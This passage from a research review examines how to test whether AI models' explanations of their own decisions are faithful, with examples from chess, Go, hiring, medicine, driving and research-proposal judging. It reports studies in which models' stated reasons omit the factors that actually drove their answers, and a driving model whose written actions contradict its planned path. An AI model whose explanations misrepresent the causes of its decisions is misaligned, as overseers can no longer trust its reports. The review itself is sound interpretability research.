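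Even the largest model learned to use weights close to the planted ones before its reports became accurate. After 1,000 steps of the main training run, the weights it used had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it used. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained in reporting.

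Atkinson and colleagues think the model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough in the network. They trained 32 pairs of models on further characters, each pair with one good and one poor reporter. The added training mattered most for reporting at layer 38 of 64 in both groups. It mattered most for choosing at layer 38 in the good reporters and at layer 49 in the poor ones, and information that first appears at layer 49 comes too late for a process at layer 38 to use.

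An experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model supports this explanation. The model couldn't report its weights when Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers, but its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. So a failure to report can depend on where training stored the rule, and Ryd's models might have done better if training had been limited to their early layers.

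Longer training might also have helped, but it risks weakening the models' general ability to write coherent explanations. That ability declined in the chess task, where Ryd trained for longest, even though Ryd had mixed ordinary instructions into the training to preserve it. Without those instructions, it disappeared completely. The models had also learned the tasks narrowly. On the sorting task, they did notably worse when they had to insert a number into a sorted list. A useful control would be asking the trained model to explain a chess move that someone else had played. If it can't do that either, its failure to explain its own move is weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge.

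Ryd's results are therefore good evidence that a model can follow a rule without being able to state it, but poor evidence about what much larger models can do. The lookup task would be easy to repeat on a larger model.

### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

Even an accurate report may not depend on the rule it describes. Training on Macbeth's choices could teach the model to pick flats with high ceilings and, separately, to describe Macbeth as someone who likes high ceilings. The report would be true, but the preference behind the choice would not have helped produce it. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, and point out that it affects most experiments of this kind, including Plunkett's own. Singh and colleagues credit the preference study with strong controls against guessing, but also note that its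 models may have been reporting stored facts about themselves.

To rule this out, a tester has to change the internal state directly and see whether the report changes with it. This is hard for a preference but easy for a single number inside the network. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report such numbers, for example how active one neuron was at a given word. With ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports mostly did not change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to predict the number from other signals that usually accompany it.

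Tang and colleagues then included overwritten values in the training, and the reports tracked the real value much better. The skill didn't extend to neurons or layers outside the training, and one neuron's activity is far simpler to report than a reason for a chess move. Still, a model trained to explain itself can score high on ordinary cases even if its reports don't depend on its internal values at all.

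### Teaching models to explain themselves

Researchers can also train a model to explain causes that nobody planted if they measure those causes first. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They removed the hint, recorded whether and how the answer changed, and trained a copy of the model to predict this. They did the same for the results of activation patching. An explanation counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer changed and what the new answer was.

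| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The gap between the first two rows suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. With the hints, though, Qwen could get this advantage by answering the question as if the hint weren't there, while Llama had to predict another model's answer. Qwen's answer would still be useful to a tester, but getting it this way is closer to rerunning the decision than to observing its cause. In a third task, describing what parts of Llama-3.1-8B's activity represent, the older Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B, so the advantage isn't unique to the model being explained.

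Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, so that its explanations describe how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this needn't happen if the training also holds the model's behaviour close to the original. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though every training label described the old behaviour. When they patched the model's activity, the effects on its answers and on its explanations correlated at 0.89, which is good evidence that the two share a cause. Without the constraint on behaviour, the correlation was 0.53 and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

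In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models to have odd habits, such as always choosing the cheapest home, and then trained one small add-on to make any of them describe its habit. In tests on new habits of similar kinds, the success rate rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the add-on, it stayed below 10% at every size.

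But when Shenoy and colleagues attached the add-on to models without these habits, it tended to falsely report habits from its training set. Any such method therefore needs a second control, a model with nothing planted. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) includes one among its eight test settings. Across the eight, its own method averages a success rate of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for introspection adapters.

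### Planting a reason in a chess model

None of these experiments trained a model to choose chess moves by a known rule, but this is possible because many positions offer several moves that are about equally good. A researcher could train a model to choose among them using randomly set weights for features such as king safety, open files and pawn structure, which would weaken its play only slightly. The researcher could then infer the learned weights from the model's later choices and check whether its explanations name the features that most influenced the choice in each position. The model before training would serve as the guessing control.

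To teach a chess model to explain its ordinary moves, researchers could combine Li and colleagues' method with edits to the board. They would ask the model whether it would still move its rook to e1 if the knight stood on b6, and get the right answer by running the model on that position. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards explanations for mentioning a factor if, and only if, it changed the decision, and that reward would suit this training. Bhaskar and colleagues selected QUEEN's training explanations for better variations, which doesn't test whether the stated reasons affected the move. Ryd's proposal to reward explanations that a judge finds sensible and true to the board doesn't test this either, although Ryd would afterwards check whether the model had become better at reporting on itself in other tasks.

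However, the training would have the same faults as the edits. A model in KataGo's place would learn to explain the capture at E1 by citing the two distant empty points that its choice had depended on. That explanation would be correct but useless to anyone who wanted to understand the move.

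## What expert players can and cannot judge

Testing whether an explanation helps people requires human participants, and studies of chess explanations often use strong players. Researchers could ask these players to judge whether the claim about the game is right, whether the explanation is useful, and whether it reports what produced the move.

Strong players can do the first two jobs in part, but however well they play, they can't do the third by reading alone. Suppose two programs both move the rook to e1 and write that this stops the knight, but only one chose the move for that reason. The position, move and text are identical, so an expert who sees nothing else can't tell the programs apart. An expert might manage it by also reading the search records or running both programs on edited boards, but the evidence would then come from the records or the test results.

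### Rating commentary

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, asked five players to rate 250 comments on 50 chess moves. The players all had Chess.com ratings above 1500, with an average of 1776, which makes them good amateurs but not masters. Each move had five comments:

- one by a user of the chess forum that the games came from
- one by an older program that had learned from the forum's comments
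- one by GPT-4o alone
- one by GPT-4o with an engine's evaluation of the move
- one by GPT-4o with the evaluation and a list of relevant concepts

To make the list, Kim and colleagues used concept vectors to measure 21 concepts, such as king safety and passed pawns, in Leela's activity before and after the move. They then told GPT-4o which concepts had changed most. The players' average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

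| Source of the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Words per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum users | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| Older program | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with engine | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with engine and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

The older program did best on correctness, probably because its comments, such as "Black moves his queen to a safe square," contain little that could be wrong.

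The players agreed with each other much more about correctness than about anything else. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, they scored 0.54 for correctness, about 0.24 for relevance and completeness, and 0.18 for clarity. This would make sense if correctness depends on facts about the position and the other qualities depend partly on taste. But the players still disagreed a lot about correctness, even though an engine or the rules could often settle the claims they were judging.

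The players also sorted the errors by type. Adding the engine and the concepts reduced the rate of comments with illegal moves or non-existent pieces from 0.46 to 0.20, and tactical misunderstandings from 0.46 to 0.26. The rate of misunderstandings about long-term advantages stayed at 0.28. The concepts may not have helped with these errors, or players at this level may not be able to spot them reliably. Having much stronger players repeat the ratings would be worthwhile, because explanations of surprising moves often depend on claims about long-term advantages.

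Nobody asked the players whether the comments gave the real reasons for the moves, and their ratings don't establish this. The moves came from games on the forum, so neither GPT-4o nor Leela had chosen them. The system whose comments were rated highest for relevance and completeness therefore had no access to whatever had led to the moves.

Still, replacing the players with a language model would be a mistake. Kim and colleagues also built an automatic grader from a language model with engine support. It gave GPT-4o's unaided comments 0.79 for relevance and the forum users' comments 0.51, while the players rated the two almost equally, at 0.49 and 0.52.

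### Playing with an explanation in hand

Since players disagree about how good an explanation is, it may be better to measure what they can do with it. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, gave players a chess puzzle with a description of how to play it, and had Stockfish evaluate the position they reached. The score is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · c))

where c is the player's advantage in centipawns. An even position scores 0.5 and an extra pawn about 0.59.

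A player could do well by memorising one line from the description, so Cui and colleagues also tested other lines. After each of the player's moves, Stockfish supplied the opponent's three best replies, and the player had to answer all of them. The test then continued from the player's worst answer.

Cui and colleagues had 30 university students each play 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Each student had no description for ten puzzles, the book's solution for ten, and a description by OpenAI's o3 for ten. To write its descriptions, o3 was given Stockfish's best moves against the opponent's three main replies. The researchers rotated the puzzles between the three conditions so that no condition had easier ones.

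| What the students had | Score against the best reply only | Score with three replies tested |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| The book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| o3's description | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of description clearly helped. The differences between them are small compared with the standard deviation of the scores, which was about 0.12, so it is hard to say which was better. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3's descriptions convey the main line well but the opponent's other replies less well. The book's solutions are much shorter and mostly give the idea behind the moves, which may be easier to apply to an unexpected reply.

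A false description can still help a player. In one puzzle, o3's advice to the students was to start by "grabbing the d-pawn" with the queen, but the piece on that square was a knight. In another, which Cui and colleagues gave only to language models, o3's advice was to capture a knight on d6 with Black's king, but the piece was a rook. Both moves were right, so a player who followed the advice would have scored well. The usefulness test can't detect such errors unless they confuse the player, which is a good reason to check the claim about the game separately.

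True statements can also be useless. Cui and colleagues gave language models the themes that Lichess lists for a puzzle, without any moves. With the themes, o3's score fell from 0.622 to 0.611. With a description based on Stockfish's lines, it rose to 0.813, where perfect play would have scored 0.877. In the puzzle with the rook on d6, the advice that o3 and a second model, gpt-oss-120b, produced from the themes recommended a capture by the queen, although the only legal capture was by the king.

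This is compatible with the high ratings that Kim and colleagues' players gave to comments based on concepts, because those players could already see the move and only had to judge an explanation of it. A comment like "This supports the passed pawn" can help someone appreciate a move on the board without helping them find the next one.

The score also depends on the player. Cui and colleagues repeated the test in xiangqi (Chinese chess), which o3 plays badly. Even when given the engine's lines, o3 scored only 0.453 out of a possible 0.651, whereas in chess it scored 0.851 out of 0.877 with the same kind of help. A low score may therefore result from a weak player, and Cui and colleagues warn against treating the scores as an absolute measure of the descriptions.

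Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the engine's strategy well enough for a player to choose the same moves. This is close to Parfenova's recoverability, and it doesn't test whether the description is right about what caused the engine to choose a move. The students would have played just as well from a description in which every reason was invented, as long as it gave the right moves.

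### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The players in these studies were amateurs. Schut and colleagues instead used four of the world's best players to test concepts extracted from AlphaZero's preferred and rejected lines. They thank the four by name in the preprint: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700.

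In the study, each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeated ones twice. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the number of correct answers.

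| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(The preprint has 44% for the last figure, which would be 7 of 16.)

All four improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers to 24. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The journal version reports a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If each concept counts as one observation, the smallest standard error that fits these results is about 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be luck but is weaker evidence than the reported standard error suggests.

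It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The study had no control group, so they might have improved because they got used to the format, or because AlphaZero's lines taught them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but think that players at this level are less susceptible to it. They used a suitable control in an earlier test of whether a weaker network could learn each concept. One copy of the network studied examples of the concept, another studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the first improved more. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions as a control, though finding four more grandmasters would not have been easy.

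An answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. An equally good alternative would have counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues note that in the final phase the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one, which also counted as wrong.

The grandmasters saw only moves, never a stated reason or the name of a concept, so any reasons in their comments are their own. In one position, AlphaZero played 21.Qd2 as part of a plan to push the b-pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster had wanted to play 21.g5. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster wrote that the queen move stops Black's knight from coming to e4 and protects the pawn on f4, and called the plan with the b-pawn "not natural". The first two remarks are good claims about the game that an engine could check. But the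 grandmaster could not tell whether either of them led AlphaZero to play the move, having seen only part of the search and nothing inside the network.

Two players can also choose the same move for different reasons. In another position, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, g4, before seeing any of its lines. AlphaZero's line then moved the queen to g2, which the grandmaster said "didn't occur to me". The study rightly counted g4 as a correct answer, but the grandmaster's reasons for choosing it could not have included that queen move.

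Schut and colleagues had much better access to AlphaZero than the grandmasters did, and still found its reasons hard to put into words. They write that their descriptions of the concepts may not capture them fully. They also concede that it may not be clear what two moves from the same concept, 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2, have in common.

### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

In chess, engines are so much stronger than people that an expert who disagrees with one about a move is usually wrong. But on one famous Go problem, experts and an engine corrected each other. It is the 120th problem in the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, and many players consider it the hardest ever composed. Black moves first, and the task is to find the result of perfect play. The solution involves large groups of stones in very close fights, where an early choice can matter a hundred moves later.

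According to a 2019 post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, earlier Go programs misjudged the problem almost completely. They missed key moves that people had found, because the shapes were so unlike those in ordinary games. KataGo's developer therefore trained it on this problem for a week. About 70% of its practice games began from the problem, most of them partway through lines that people had analysed or that KataGo itself preferred. KataGo did not receive the analysts' opinions about which moves were best. The training also adjusted the score needed to win, so that every point mattered.

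After training, KataGo confirmed most of the surprising moves that people had found. One of them, the guzumi, is among the strangest in the main line, and KataGo began choosing it only in the last few days of training. This is good evidence for the human analysis, but it isn't fully independent, because many of KataGo's practice games began from positions in that analysis. KataGo may therefore have had less to find on its own than a program that started only from the original position.

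KataGo's analysis also differed from the experts'. In the best line people knew, Black won by 3 points. KataGo found three new moves along that line, and its analysis had White winning by 2, or at least by 1. The margin is uncertain partly because KataGo didn't support Japanese scoring at the time, and other scoring systems can give a result that differs by a point. Some of KataGo's estimates also proved far off when the developer played the lines out, and it sometimes needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

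The professional Michael Redmond made a preliminary analysis of KataGo's lines, and the early human study seemed to support the new moves. Thomas Redecker, who had helped write a detailed analysis of the problem before KataGo's training, continued the work with other analysts. *KataGo's Bad-Shape Move in the Left Centre* (Redecker, 2022) starts from a White win by 1 and follows one variation move by move. At one point Redecker judges a solid connection suggested by KataGo to be Black's best answer, and later replaces KataGo's continuation with a simpler one. Redecker then counts the points in two branches. White gains a point in one and wins by 2, but loses five points in the other, which depends on a race to capture, so Black wins by 4.

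By 2022, the analysts had changed their conclusion from a Black win by 3 to a White win by 1. The new conclusion comes from careful analysis, not a proof, and Husna and Müller's exact solver cannot handle this kind of problem.

The case shows that experts can judge a claim about the game that is too deep to see at a glance by splitting it into smaller claims, such as whether a group survives or how many points a branch is worth, and checking these one at a time. But their counts don't explain why KataGo chose its moves. The best evidence about that comes from its training. KataGo's earlier network missed many of the key ideas, and the same network found them after a week of training on the problem, so its preference for the guzumi very probably came from that training and not from its general knowledge of Go.

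### When players explain their own thinking

A player seems better placed to explain a move they chose themselves. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tested this by recording where chess experts looked while they tried to solve a problem.

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a chess position that White can win with a smothered mate, a well-known five-move sequence in which White gives up the queen and mates with a knight. A less familiar sequence mates in three moves. The players had to find the shortest win. They quickly saw the smothered mate, then said they were looking for something shorter. None of those in the eye-movement study found it. The recordings showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one.

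The researchers also ran, in effect, a counterfactual test by moving Black's bishop from c6 to h5, where it guards a square that the smothered mate needs. The three-move mate still worked, and every player in a second, equally strong group found it. The first group had therefore missed the shorter mate because the familiar smothered mate kept them from seeing it, not because it was too hard for them.

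Much stronger players can have the same difficulty. In an earlier experiment with the same two positions, half of the International Masters and 18% of the Masters found the three-move mate when the smothered mate was also available. All of them found it when the smothered mate was not available. In Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, Bilalić and McLeod recall telling players that the three-move mate had also been possible in the first position. One player replied, "No, it is impossible," and insisted that it must have been a different problem.

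A player in the first group might have explained, "I chose the smothered mate because I looked for a shorter win and there wasn't one." In fact there was a mate in three, and the explanation is also at best misleading about the cause. The player did intend to look for a shorter win but hardly looked where it could be found, and chose the smothered mate because that first idea had held their attention. The player believed the explanation, and a reader who knew only the smothered mate would have found it plausible. To show what was wrong with it, the researchers needed a record of the decision and an edited board, as they would have for a program.

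Eye movements are only a partial record of what players think about, since people can look at one square while thinking about another. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave 17 experts and 17 novices a problem in which a familiar attacking move was good but a move elsewhere on the board was better. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move and kept looking at that part of the board throughout. The nine experts who found a better move gradually looked away but often looked back briefly, apparently to work out how their move would affect the pieces there. Their total looking time alone would have made them seem more stuck on the familiar move than they were.

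Sheridan and Reingold also interviewed the players afterwards, and much of what they said matched the recordings of their eye movements. Most said they had considered the familiar move first, and the experts had looked at that area of the board within about 0.4 seconds on average. The experts who found the better move said they had ruled out a mate and then looked elsewhere, which matches their gradual shift of attention. But the interviewers had shown the players each position with the area of the familiar move outlined, which may have prompted some of these answers.

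Players can report some of their thinking fairly well, such as which move they considered first. They are much less reliable about what they failed to consider, because they can't notice what they never attended to. Players who annotate their own games often write that there was nothing better. An engine can check whether that is true, but it is much harder to establish whether the player really looked for a better move, since few players have their eye movements recorded during a game.

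## Checking explanations where no engine or rulebook can settle the matter

A chess engine can check a player's claim that there was no better move. Most decisions that people want a model to explain, such as which applicant to hire or how to treat a patient, have no comparable check. A model's explanation of a hiring decision might be that one applicant has more experience. That may be easy to verify, but often nobody can prove that the extra experience made this applicant the right choice.

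The lack of an engine or rulebook mainly affects tests of an explanation's claims about the case, because those tests need an independent standard. A tester can check the claim about what caused the decision without knowing whether the decision was right, but needs access to the system that made it.

| Test | What the tester needs | What is lost outside games |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the claim about the game | An independent standard, such as an endgame table | Usually the standard itself |
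| Changing the input and rerunning the decision | A system the tester can run | Clean edits and cheap repetition |
| Probes, ablation and activation patching | The network's internal activity | Clean edits, which supply pairs of inputs to compare |
| Training on a known rule | A model the tester can train | A complete list of options, unless the tester invents a task with fixed choices |

Moving a knight from d7 to b6 leaves the other pieces where they were, but changing an applicant's age from 54 to 26 makes thirty years of experience impossible, so the tester must change the experience too or leave an absurd CV. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to ask it repeatedly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this variation as one reason why existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves. Fluri and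 colleagues could compare Leela's values in 200,000 positions, but a test that needs dozens of written answers to every edited question will cover far fewer cases. The tester also can't list everything a doctor might do next, whereas a short program can list every legal move in a chess position.

### Editing a question instead of a board

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, showed that counterfactual tests can work without an engine or rulebook. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

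Their method turns this kind of comparison into a score:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, genders and skills.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept swapped or removed and the rest unchanged.
3. The model under test answers the original and each edited question 50 times. The concept's effect is the size of the change in its answers.
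4. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records how often they imply that each concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the measured effects.

For each edit, the effect is

Σ p_after · ln(p_after / p_before)

summed over the possible answers, where each p is the share of runs that gave that answer. In the nursing example, the effect of gender is 0.70 · ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30 / 0.74), or about 0.42. If the swap had made no difference, it would be 0.

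Fifty runs give only a rough estimate, so Matton and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all the questions in a dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. The estimates for each question therefore also use data from the others. They used 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. A perfect score is 1, and the 90% intervals are in brackets.

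| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-bias questions | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical questions | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but the individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent.

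| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Rate in its explanations | Effect on GPT-4o | Rate in its explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Which man was rich | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and said, correctly, that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both models often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. So the mention of wealth had contributed to their refusal to choose. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models cautious when a question mentions social identity, and that the models' explanations hide this.

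GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 on this question even though its explanations almost never mention the men's wealth, which had a substantial effect on its answers. With only three concepts, getting the one with the largest effect right is enough for a high correlation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.45, but all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, so there is almost no variation to correlate, and its score must come largely from the other questions. A list of what the explanations left out is more useful than either score.

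In one medical question, Claude had to choose long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10. The researchers could find this mismatch without knowing which treatment was right.

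For the medical questions, Matton and colleagues only removed concepts, because it is hard to say what effect a small change in a clinical measurement should have. GPT-4o also made occasional mistakes in its edits. MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they’re lying?*, an account of the study from the institute where Matton works, adds that the method can underestimate a concept's effect when other concepts in the question are closely related to it. If a CV gives both an age and a graduation date and only one is removed, the model can still infer it from the other. Spinnato's two rooks pose the same problem, and Matton and colleagues propose the same remedy, which is to edit several concepts at once.

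### What changes the score

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues used this measure in *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (2025) to find out whether prompting and training make explanations more faithful. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama models on 20 questions from each of the same two sources.

Prompting seemed to affect the scores a great deal. On the social-bias questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.61 with a standard prompt and no worked examples, 0.42 when it explained its answer afterwards, and 0.25 when the researchers had it write out its reasoning and then evaluated the answer separately. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the scores on medical questions from 0.08 to 0.22 for the larger Llama and from 0.02 to 0.29 for the smaller one.

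More accurate models didn't get higher faithfulness scores. With no worked examples, GPT-4.1-mini answered 92% of the medical questions correctly and scored 0.17, while the smaller Llama answered 44% correctly and scored 0.29.

These differences are uncertain because the 90% intervals extend about 0.3 in each direction. The intervals overlap even for the fall from 0.61 to 0.25, and the differences on medical questions could easily be chance. McMillan and colleagues also point out that models without instruction tuning write long, confusing explanations and change their answers erratically after edits, so some of the gain may come from tidier output that is easier to grade.

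### Stated reasons on the road

Driving falls between games and medicine because a tester can check part of an explanation against the road. Researchers in the field also tend to trust written reasoning. Barez and colleagues surveyed recent papers that used such reasoning and found that 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems presented it as a way to interpret the system.

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, which produces a written explanation and a planned path from camera video. Separate parts of the model produce the text and the path, so the two can disagree. The researchers ran the model three times on each of 100 clips.

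Suppose the model writes that it is stopping for the pedestrian ahead. This would be wrong if there were no pedestrian, if the planned path didn't stop, or if the car were stopping for something else. Mayumu and colleagues had ground truth for the first two. Automatic labels listed the vehicles and people around the car, and the planned path counted as a stop if its final speed was below 0.5 metres per second.

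The score for how well the text matched the scene was the number of things both mentioned and present nearby, divided by the number either mentioned or present nearby. If the text mentions a car ahead and a pedestrian, and the labels show a car ahead and a car crossing, the score is one third. The average score was 35.3%. The stated action matched the path in 49.6% of cases. The study's headline result, 42.5%, is the mean of these two figures.

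A separate comparison of the text and path, without the scene, gave an average consistency of 48.3%. The path continued without stopping in 37.9% of cases where the text described a stop, but it always matched when the text described staying in lane or nudging sideways.

The 48.3% is hard to interpret. It is lower than the rate for any of the four actions the study reports separately, and the study counts only 78 mismatches although more than half of the 300 runs had low consistency. Perhaps the keyword search found no action in many explanations and scored them as inconsistent. The figure for stops is better evidence. It also shows that a tester can identify false explanations without a standard of good driving, because an explanation that announces a stop is false if the car plans to keep going, whether or not it should stop.

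The study also counts 94 cases, a third of the total, in which the text failed to mention a nearby pedestrian. "Nearby" means up to 30 metres in front of or behind the car and up to 15 metres to either side, which can include people on the pavement who had no effect on the car's path. An explanation that left them out may have been faithful. To find out, the researchers would have to edit the pedestrian out of the video and see whether the path changed.

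They used a cruder edit, blurring the front cameras' images and covering a tenth of the area. In 83.4% of 265 runs, both the text and the path changed, which they classed as faithful. In 14.3%, only the path changed, which they called a silent failure because anyone monitoring the text would miss it. But in 88 of the 100 original clips, the text also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, so a change in the text after blurring is weak evidence that the text was following the path. A silent failure may also be harmless, since "keeping my distance from the car ahead" could be the true reason for two slightly different paths.

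### A certified proof with a disputed origin

In mathematics, a proof checker provides a better standard than any chess engine. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. It settles whether the proof is right but doesn't show how anyone found it.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, illustrates the difference. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and OpenAI published it on 8 September 2026. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This claim is settled because a computer has checked the proof.

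An engine or rulebook may not be able to settle where a method came from. A company might say its AI agents found the method by themselves, while a mathematician says it came from unpublished work the mathematician had typed into the company's coding tool.

The proof would pass the checker whichever account is true, so evidence of the method's origin would have to come from records, such as the instructions people gave the agents, the agents' logs and the dates of the model's training data. It could also help to rerun the task with instructions that don't hint at the method and a copy of the model from before the mathematician used the tool. If that copy found the same method, the agents could have found it without the mathematician's work. This still wouldn't show where the method came from the first time, just as running KataGo on move 37 doesn't show what happened inside AlphaGo.

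### When experts are the only standard

In many fields the best available standard is the opinion of experienced people. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could use an engine to check their claims about the game. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies the task of deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, where no such check exists.

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

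Neither figure is precise. With 92 pairs, the margin of error for a model is about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. None of the other leading models in the study did clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues usually had to combine scores from different people to get the human estimate. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

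These human figures also apply only to pairs selected for a clear preference. Across all pairs, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their discussion pair on 53% of comparisons before the discussions and 49% afterwards, about what chance would give. Agreement reached 68% only when the researcher was strongly confident after discussion. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so more time might have helped. If a model explains that it preferred a proposal because the experiment was more likely to succeed, asking an expert would often not show whether it was. Even unanimous experts could be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposed research to check.

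The models' reasons were easier to test than their verdicts. Each pair of proposals came with the research question that had prompted it, and the instructions told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered this question. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications suggested that the models had focused on this anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, agreement with the experts on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. This counterfactual test supports what the justifications suggested, though there were only 18 such pairs. The researchers also swapped the order of the two proposals, which shifted some models' probabilities by up to 25 points, so an explanation that cites only the proposals' merits can omit a real influence on the verdict.

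### Whether measures of faithfulness agree

If nothing outside the model can confirm what caused its decision, a tester can at least check whether different tests give the same result. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) was the first work to compare the existing tests with each other on the same models and data, because there was no ground truth to check them against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an "open validation problem".

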